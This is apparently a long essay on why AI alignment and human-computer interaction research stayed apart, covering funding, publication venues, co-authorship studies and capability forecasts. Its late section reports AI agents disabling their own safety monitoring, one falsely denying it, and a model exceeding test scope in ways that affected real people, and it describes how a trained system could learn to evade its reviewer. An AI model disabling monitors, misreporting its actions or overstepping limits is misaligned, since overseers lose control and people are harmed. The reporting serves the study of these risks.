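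Later that year, Carroll, Shah, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested how well AI agents cooperate with people. Programs had become very strong at games such as Go by playing against copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, they explained why this training works in competition but may fail in cooperation. In their examples, an agent that expects perfect play gets a reward of 7 instead of 3 when an opponent blunders, but 1 instead of 8 when a partner does.

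The researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The game had five kitchens. One was so cramped that the cooks kept colliding, and in another neither cook could make and deliver soup alone.

The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing, which gave them 12 to 17 usable games per kitchen. They trained one program to imitate the players in half of these games and a second to imitate the players in the other half. Next, they trained each agent with copies of itself, with a varied population of other AI agents, or with the first imitator. Finally, they paired each agent with the second imitator, as a stand-in for a person, and then with real people.

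Agents trained only with other AI scored very well with each other but far worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the human imitator did much better with it. In the test with people, 60 online workers each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (*p* = .01 against self-play and *p* < .01 against the population method).

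A possible reason appeared in a ring-shaped kitchen, where agents trained with copies of themselves usually expected everyone to walk in one particular direction. When a person came the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person gave up and moved. The agent trained with the imitator took the shortest route when fetching soup but often followed the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

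The advantage was smaller with real people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned the stubborn agents' habits and kept out of their way. An HCI researcher would want to measure that effort, since a team can score well even if the person does all the adapting. In one kitchen, the agent trained with the imitator left most of the hard work to its partner. The team score also doesn't measure whether people understood the agent or felt in control.

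The study has other limits. The imitators were poor models of people in two of the kitchens, and unlike real players, they didn't learn during a game. Training with an erratic partner might also help by exposing the agent to more situations. The researchers thought this unlikely, because training with a varied population had not solved the problem, but they couldn't rule it out.

Their paper cites Engelbart on augmentation and acknowledges that human-robot interaction researchers already knew not to treat people as perfect. Both Open Philanthropy and the NSF funded the work, so separate funding did not make collaboration impossible. Later papers continued this line of research. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people and asked the players to rate them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, only one of the four scored higher than an expert human partner.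 *CooT* (2025) also recruited people to play the game. These studies brought human participants into AI research, but usually to find out which agent was best.

### Neighboring workshops, 2021–2022

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held its first workshop on human-centered AI online in December 2021. According to the NeurIPS (2021) site, the organizers wanted to bring the conference's researchers together with HCI researchers. The organizers included Adrian Weller of Cambridge, who had spoken at Asilomar about machines that learn values. Shneiderman was among the contributors. The organizers suggested 15 themes, including fairness, privacy, explanation, and whether the person or the AI should take the initiative, but none of the themes mentioned alignment or catastrophic risk.

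The second workshop, in December 2022, came slightly closer to alignment research. Its program (NeurIPS, 2022) includes a talk called "Beyond Safety", on a value-sensitive approach to designing AI, and a poster that revisits value alignment. The rest of the program is mostly about explanation, creative work, data and participation.

NeurIPS held a separate workshop on machine-learning safety that year. Two researchers from Russell's center won its award for risk analysis, according to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (2023). Their paper was about learning from people with different kinds of expertise, which would have suited the human-centered workshop just as well.

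Russell's center made a similar division between its two linked workshops that autumn, leaving human-centered design to the second. The first, on provably safe AI, had 51 participants. Russell lists specialists in formal methods, control theory, game theory, philosophy, medicine and law among them, but none in HCI.

### Why no shared field followed

Some researchers did argue for joining the two sets of concerns. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had both been at Asilomar, wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that the debate about AI should not be divided into near-term and long-term camps. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that those labels confuse several distinctions, such as how advanced a system is and how certain its harms are. Both papers were mainly about the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics. They gave reasons for those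 two camps to talk to each other, but didn't propose experiments to run with HCI researchers.

Andrus and colleagues came closer to a practical plan in 2021. One of them worked at the Partnership on AI and another at Russell's center. Since most ethics teaching in computer science was for undergraduates, they proposed that graduate students in AI work on real public problems as part of their training, much as law students do in legal clinics. This could have produced researchers who were comfortable in more than one field. But a university would have had to pay for it, and students would have spent time on work that might not help their careers in their own specialty.

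The earlier contacts had the same weakness. A panel or weekend workshop requires little of its participants, who can listen politely and then return to the research that earns them jobs and grants. Separate funders, conferences and standards of evidence made that the easier choice. Horvitz, Dragan and Weller each worked in both communities, but their students and colleagues didn't have to do the same.

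The two communities also lacked a system that both needed to study. HCI researchers were testing voice assistants and photo albums, which millions of people used but posed little danger of escaping control. Alignment researchers were testing agents in simple games or reasoning about hypothetical machines. Irving and Askell expected research on machines and research on people to merge as AI advanced, and wanted to start the human experiments early. Few HCI researchers had a reason to join them until language models could hold the kind of debate they had in mind.

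## Separate funders, venues and standards of evidence

In the summer of 2016 Stuart Russell had an application before the NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years for his work at Berkeley, but competition was stiff and a decision was many months away. Open Philanthropy chose to fund the work without waiting for the NSF's decision, and on August 29 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years.

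### Who paid for the work

Open Philanthropy wanted to create a field as well as support a professor. It expected the center to attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else, and to give AI safety a secure place within computer science. Its staff had been studying how philanthropists build new fields, and thought that funding academic centers was a very common part of that work.

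Russell had other money, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of it was already committed or soon would be. He thought the center could spend up to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give a substantial amount soon. It estimated a 50 percent chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation among Open Philanthropy's technical advisors.

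Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a renewal of $11,955,246 over another five years. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,126,160 to a nonprofit that supports the center, for a computer cluster and a part-time administrator to look after it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in about two years from January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer is a news site that gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, so the funding extends to news coverage as well. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, calls Coefficient Giving the largest funder of AI safety work. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, more than 60 percent named a particular field-building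 project among the main influences on their career path. People often misremember why they chose a career, and both organizations have an interest in the answer, but the result fits the 2016 plan.

HCI had a broader mix of funders, who did not share a single cause. NSF's Human-Centered Computing program, which NSF says absorbed an older program on human-computer interaction, has supported scholars in fields from design to the social sciences. Google funded the interviews about its own guidebook, and donors helped Stanford plan its institute. NSF, the bank Capital One and the chipmaker Intel together invested $100 million in five AI institutes and a central hub, which covered human-AI collaboration among other subjects.

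HCI also recruits and trains its own researchers. NJIT's *NSF Student Travel Grant for The ACM (Association of Computing Machinery) CHI* describes an award that pays for 20 American graduate students to attend a dissertation workshop at CHI 2026, a type of event CHI has run since 1986. A student at CHI can study almost anything about people and computers, whereas Open Philanthropy was paying for work on a particular danger.

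The two groups of funders sometimes worked together. In 2023 the NSF, Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, invited proposals for a joint program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers. The NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, on subjects such as robots that need an automatic supervisor, power grids under unusual conditions, and mathematical guarantees for generative AI. None of the 11 summaries mentions studying the people who would use these systems, so the program did not bring in HCI. The NSF has since archived the program.

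### Where the work appeared

HCI researchers publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, especially CHI and CSCW, the conference on computer-supported cooperative work. University researchers usually need approval from an ethics board before observing or questioning people. Reviewers expect the paper to explain who took part and what they were asked to do.

Alignment researchers also publish at conferences such as NeurIPS, but many post their results online first, as most machine-learning researchers do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the leading edge of AI is like three years elsewhere. Some researchers post first, or only, on the web forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to earn the trust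 of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify, so publishing many papers at CHI presumably isn't either.

The AI researcher David Krueger asked people outside universities why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first reason is a good one if they do work with all the right people, but natural language processing researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, keep reinventing existing methods.

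Researchers who skip formal review can still get detailed criticism within days, and peer review in computer science has its own problems, including overworked reviewers who have chatbots write their reviews. The bigger worry is that the informal critics share the researchers' assumptions. A paper quoted in Transformer discusses "scheming", in which an AI system allegedly pursues hidden goals. The paper warns that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the studies on scheming and may read too much into a model's behavior, as ape-language researchers did with apes 50 years earlier.

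Companies also screen their researchers' papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. HCI researchers at companies face legal review too, as the Google guidebook study did, so company screening is not a clear difference between the two fields.

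### The culture of AI safety

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these habits are connected. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from the study of existential risk, from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

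The study examines four activities through which the community grows and forms its views: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes up a career in reducing AI risk, and gets a job building language models at a technology company, while reading safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Such a student could go from first interest to a senior job without ever meeting an HCI researcher, though the study doesn't make this point.

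In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sped up the process by giving large grants to organizations and people in this community. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community carried on.

The study persuasively explains how a community can sustain itself. It explains less convincingly why that community stayed away from HCI, because other communities were deliberately left out of its scope. HCI has its own conferences, training events and favorite methods, and a similar study of CHI might find a culture just as hard for outsiders to enter.

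### Who writes with whom

Three later studies tried to measure the distance between fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at co-authors. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. Their method had four steps:

1. Keep every paper that contains at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.
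2. Have a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers on other subjects, which left 6,442.
3. Score each paper by the share of its keywords that come from the safety list, and score each author by their papers.
4. Link authors who have written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

One study found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined authors in the same camp. If people in two camps of roughly equal size chose co-authors at random, about half the links would be within a camp.

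The figure probably overstates the separation. Authors are labeled by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors automatically share part of their label. A "pure" safety author and a "pure" ethics author can't have a joint paper in the data, because it would have to contain no keywords from either field, and step 1 would have removed it. Every link between the camps must therefore involve someone with a mixed record. Such people make up 51 percent of the 4,564 authors, and the study must have counted at least some of them in one camp or the other. Roytburg and Miller's own definitions therefore don't support their description of the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

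Roytburg and Miller's other well-known figure has a similar problem. In the abstract, they write that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the camps, but in the results section they measure authors instead. There they report that 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors from one camp to the other pass through the best-connected 5 percent of people. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, because a few prolific people connect the network regardless of how they are labeled.

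The study's best evidence of separation is less dramatic. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. But only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics are that close, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from the safety camp than from their own.

The study is of little help with HCI, because its 12 conferences don't include CHI or CSCW and its keywords split HCI's ideas between the two camps. "Value-sensitive design", "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" count as ethics, while "human feedback" and "explainability" count as safety. A researcher who tested whether users understood an explanation of an AI system could end up in either camp. The keywords also picked up many irrelevant papers, with false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety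 and 56 percent for ethics in a test on 225 papers. The language model in step 2 removed many of these mistakes, but keywords alone still determined each paper's camp.

### Who discusses whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether AI ethics papers discuss AI safety and vice versa. For AI ethics, they took all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference entirely of its own, so they collected 1,780 papers from earlier surveys and the websites of 35 labs and researchers. The need for different search methods is evidence that the two fields publish differently.

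OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it discusses the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high, and each paper fell into one of four groups depending on which of its scores were high. The totals leave out 19 papers without full text.

| Group | Discusses the other field | Combines ideas | Papers |
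|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

The study counts 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a score can't show whether a paper's silence was deliberate. Someone writing about how a vision system performs on noisy images may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination. About 21 percent of the ethics papers and 34 percent of the safety papers count as disengaged because they mention the other field only in passing. The study also doesn't compare these fields with another neighboring pair, so it is hard to know whether 95.4 percent is unusually high.

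The scores are uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was moderate at best, with a kappa of 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human check was no longer independent of the model.

Although the groups are small, ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, for example by arguing that fears of losing control depend on abilities that deployed systems often lack. Papers that bridged the fields tended to discuss which values an AI system should follow and how to teach it those values. None of the 59 covered making models robust to attack, compared with 20 percent of the disengaged papers.

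Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared what AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on. Both groups study how to improve interaction between people and AI. Safety researchers often treat the person as one of several agents in a system, while ethics researchers are more concerned with how the interaction affects the person. Methods that involve affected people in design appeared only in the ethics papers. HCI researchers already know such methods and could help with the interaction problems that safety researchers study.

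### What researchers say about studying people

The third study is the most relevant to the gap between alignment and HCI because it is about methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. In the survey, 32 described their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (covering AI and the people and institutions around it), 25 as governance and 10 as normative, which mostly means philosophical. They used "human research" to mean collecting data directly from people, through anything from interviews to controlled experiments.

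Participants rated, on scales from 0 to 4, how often they used various kinds of human research and how often they would like to use them. In every area, they wanted to do more than they did. They also preferred studies in real settings to lab studies.

Survey respondents then read descriptions of four risks and rated how useful different methods would be for each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a remedy with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. For a serious present-day risk, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people an estimated 0.74 points higher than the others. This difference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers (*p* = .017) and 0.33 points smaller for future risks.

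So technical researchers do value human methods, at least for present harms. But the risk community is mainly concerned with future catastrophes, and for human extinction a technical researcher's estimated preference falls to 0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33, or 0.09, which is almost none. This is partly reasonable, since nobody can run a user study of extinction, but less so for the parts of the risk that depend on people, such as whether a supervisor notices that an AI system is deceiving them.

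When Bo and colleagues asked what got in the way, respondents rated lack of time highest, at an average of 2.6 out of 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee had to drop a planned $300,000 study of how people's brains respond to AI after losing a grant. Another said a computational paper costs under $1,000, and described a colleague who ran large human studies but longed to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work gives a good result. These are single cases, and a neuroscience experiment costs far more than a round of interviews.

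Ethics review was a smaller obstacle, averaging 1.0, but it was a bigger obstacle for technical researchers (1.6) than for sociotechnical ones (0.67), who have more practice with it. Nonprofits and companies often have no review board, so researchers there may have no formal way to get a risky study approved. A manager at one nonprofit got around this by paying for student fellowships at universities.

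Some barriers were about reputation. A student said they disguised their real interests as ordinary AI research because their adviser cared only about better benchmark scores. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. A technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Skeptics of human research also had a point, and some of the sharpest criticism came from outside the technical group. A governance researcher called existing experiments on people using AI poorly designed and badly controlled.

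Bo and colleagues work mainly in HCI and related fields, and all have done human research. They recruited most participants through a conference that attracts people interested in working across fields, and those who agreed to an interview probably liked human research more than most researchers do. Researchers at companies were underrepresented. Bo and colleagues suspect that the researchers they missed are less enthusiastic, and a survey of people who post on the Alignment Forum might well find less enthusiasm too.

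### A conference for both

Roytburg and Miller presented their study in 2026 at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring safety and ethics researchers together. Unlike AIES and FAccT, the conference attracts many technical safety researchers, along with people from companies, nonprofits and government. Roytburg and Miller praised it as a first attempt at unifying the two fields, but pointed out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

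Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed were disappointed. One said the safety groups had "money and presence", and another thought the bridging attempts were superficial and hadn't quite worked that year. Like the earlier workshops, a shared conference doesn't fund joint studies or give students a second adviser. IASEAI also aims to join safety with ethics rather than with HCI, though HCI researchers are welcome.

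### Which causes have evidence behind them

Lack of time and money is the best-supported explanation for why there is less AI safety research with human participants than researchers want. It doesn't explain why technical researchers in particular do so little of this research. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between research areas in how much lack of time, funding or participants held people back.

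Training is a more plausible explanation. Technical researchers were less sure than sociotechnical researchers how to carry out human studies (1.9 against 0.87 on the same scale), preferred existing data and collaborated less often with other disciplines. However, a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the training or the attitudes came first. People may choose technical work because they dislike the messiness of human data.

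The role of funders is mostly conjecture. The grants show that much of the money came from separate sources with different aims, but none of the three studies compared researchers by who paid them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding and community ties may be the main reasons for open hostility between safety and ethics, but say their method couldn't test this. The joint NSF program is evidence against the simplest theory, that separate funding alone kept the fields apart, because its shared money still went only to technical work.

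Researchers could measure the distance between HCI and alignment directly by collecting papers from CHI, CSCW and the alignment literature, having people who know both fields label them, and counting shared authors and citations. Doing the same for HCI and robotics would show whether the gap is unusual. Until then, the evidence for the gap comes from histories, interviews and the measured distance between two other fields.

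Publishing habits may be less a cause of the separation than a result of what people expect from AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. That person is even less likely to spend months waiting for an ethics board's approval and recruiting participants. A researcher who expects AI to remain a tool for decades has time to do both.

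## Disagreement over how capable AI would become

Human-centered writers usually expected AI to remain a tool and recommended building it as one. These are separate claims. Someone might expect machines to eventually outdo people at all mental work and still think nobody should build such machines. Someone else might think they are impossible and that companies harm workers by trying to build them. Between 2021 and 2026, people on both sides often argued about what AI could become when their real disagreement was about what anyone should build.

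### What human-centered writers expected

In his 2021 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman urged readers to give up the idea that autonomous machines could surpass or replace people in intelligence, creativity or responsibility.

He based the forecast on failures of machine learning. A Tesla drove into a white truck that its software couldn't distinguish from the sky. Google Flu Trends predicted outbreaks from searches for items such as tissues, but its predictions went wrong when people began searching differently. He concluded that such systems repeat the past and fail in new situations because they lack common sense. He defended the recommendation by blaming designs that start from machine autonomy for stock market crashes and for deaths in cars and planes. He also held that people remain responsible for what their machines do, an argument that would still apply if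 better machine learning disproved the forecast.

*How AI Fails Us* (2021) relied less on the claim that machines have limits. Siddarth wrote it with the economist Daron Acemoglu, Kate Crawford, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and others. They criticized the aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, which they described as competing with people, making machines autonomous and centralizing decisions. They accepted that machines would exceed people in many areas and saw no harm in automating those, but they objected to making human-level performance the target. In their view, a machine far below that level replaces nobody. One far above it, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gives medical researchers something they couldn't have produced themselves. A machine about as good as a worker is the most likely to take the worker's job,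 and it adds little to what the economy could already produce.

They also denied that intelligence belongs to individual minds, since people solve problems through conversation, institutions and shared memory. They argued that companies pursuing autonomous machines were creating the danger that alignment researchers then tried to remove. They credited Stuart Russell with seeing that a safe machine must keep checking with people, but pointed out that such a machine is less autonomous. They thought alignment work helped to expose the flaws in the pursuit of autonomous machines, but could do harm by making that pursuit look responsible. According to HCI International, Shneiderman recommended their paper to his email group.

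The criticism is fair, because the simplest way to avoid a dangerous autonomous machine is not to build one. But it gives less guidance on what to do if companies build one anyway.

Fei-Fei Li said little about the limits of machines and focused more on priorities. In a Guardian interview in November 2023, she said she was more concerned about existing risks. Before a summit in Paris in February 2025, she urged governments to base AI policy on "science, not science fiction". But she also helped lead the group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised lawmakers to consider dangers that nobody had yet observed. The group's draft compared these dangers to the harm from nuclear weapons, which experts could predict without seeing one explode. Li's public position therefore allowed for catastrophic risk if someone could give evidence for it.

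### Why a more capable system is harder to control

Members of the AI risk community expected machines to outperform the people supervising them, and they thought this would change what supervision requires. Someone watching a chess program much stronger than themselves can't tell which of its moves are mistakes, but they can still see who wins. A manager who approves an AI system's plan for a company's computer network, however, may not learn for months whether it was good, and may never discover that part of it was harmful.

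Training makes this worse. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten harmful actions that an engineer planted at random in a test. If developers then reward the system for actions the reviewer approves, it may learn to produce the kinds of harmful action the reviewer misses. The reviewer would then catch a smaller share despite being just as careful. An ordinary tool's faults don't adapt to its inspector in this way, which is why alignment researchers treat the control of highly capable systems as a separate problem. A clearer display helps only if someone looking in the right place can see the harm.

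Many in this community also claim that AI will advance quickly. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years. Benton thinks that companies are racing to build systems that improve themselves, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control, and that competition leads every company to spend too little on safety.

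### The 2023 statements and the replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, were among the signatories. A human-centered writer could have written parts of the letter, such as the question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" But the proposed remedy was nearly the reverse of Shneiderman's. He had wanted to pause ChatGPT's distribution while development continued, because he thought the harm came from how people used an unfinished product. The signatories wanted to pause training because they worried about what a laboratory might create, even before anyone used it.

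On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that summer in a Noema magazine article, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They considered extinction by a rogue AI possible but extremely unlikely. One species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and they argued that AI could do none of these by itself. AI depends on people for electricity and chips. To do without people, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and people could intervene at each step toward building them. Richards and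 colleagues also argued that because governments can pass only so many laws and researchers have limited time, a global campaign against extinction would take attention from surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs.

This is a good argument against sudden extinction. It is weaker against a loss of control that leaves people alive, and it assumes that people would intervene when they could, even if the next step was profitable. Richards and colleagues mainly compared manipulation to phishing, which people can learn to spot. That comparison works only while the AI is no more persuasive than a human scammer.

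Shneiderman had similar priorities. In November 2023 he welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI for turning the discussion away from "long-term worries and vague threats" toward problems that agencies could fix by a deadline. He found the declaration from that month's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in Britain, vague by comparison, though he allowed that both approaches might be needed. He thought Britain's planned AI Safety Institute could become a positive force for evaluating AI.

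### "Normal technology" and a proposed ban

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the fullest case for expecting gradual change. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguished between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

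They also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little damage without access to money, equipment or other computers, and that people decide how much access to give it. They therefore looked for ways to control AI from outside the model, through audits, monitoring, automatic cutoffs and the security rule of giving each program only the permissions it needs. They expected more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. Many human-centered writers would agree, although few had explained as fully why supervision would keep working.

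That October the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The statement contrasted superintelligence with useful AI tools and listed economic obsolescence, lost dignity and extinction among its dangers. A person could sign it without believing that superintelligence was near. It brought the risk community close to Shneiderman on what to build, though the signatories wanted a ban because they thought such machines were possible.

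### How the forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results and found that most forecasts were too low. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, made the largest errors, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
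|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a person would take | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
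| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
| Large effects on employment and GDP | None yet (most forecasters) | None by October 2026 |

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which steers people toward work on AI risk. A different selection of forecasts gives a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the boldest public predictions. By August it had settled five of them, and only one was right. The wrong ones included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, one of the most aggressive, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Together,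 these records suggest that most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, while some of the boldest overestimated how soon it would replace workers.

AI's results in mathematics are the clearest evidence against a ceiling on machine capability. In September OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Shneiderman had rejected the idea that machines could exceed "any meaningful notion" of human intelligence or creativity. Solving problems that generations of mathematicians could not solve surely meets some meaningful notion of both. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected few real-world tasks to be like chess, where AI far outperforms people, and research mathematics now looks like one of those few.

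Their forecast about adoption has been more accurate. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. However, a company that develops AI can use it in its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. They are also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic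 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Events in 2026 also tested the controls outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, published in October, described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The British institute that Shneiderman had hoped would be a positive force, by then called the AI Security Institute, found related behavior when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the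 model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Designers therefore can't assume that an installed control will stay in place. An agent can disable a monitor without wanting to escape supervision, and these incidents don't show that the systems wanted to.

METR nevertheless thought the danger of catastrophe was still low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic's "low" rating for its models as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged catastrophic risk to be low, but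 found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

People who see AI as a normal technology can reasonably cite the low rating, but it should worry them that the rating rests on the models' limited capability, which protects people only until the models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that dangerous abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

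### Does a human reviewer still help?

Human-centered AI also depends on the directly testable claim that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

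On average, people and AI working together did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations, measured by Hedges' *g* (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination still outperformed people working alone by 0.64. AI therefore augmented people in Engelbart's sense, but an employer who cared only about accuracy would often have done better to use the AI by itself.

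The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. People who were good at the task were probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

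Most of the experiments involved decisions, and the combination of people and AI did worst on those. It did better when people were creating content such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Nearly all the experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots.

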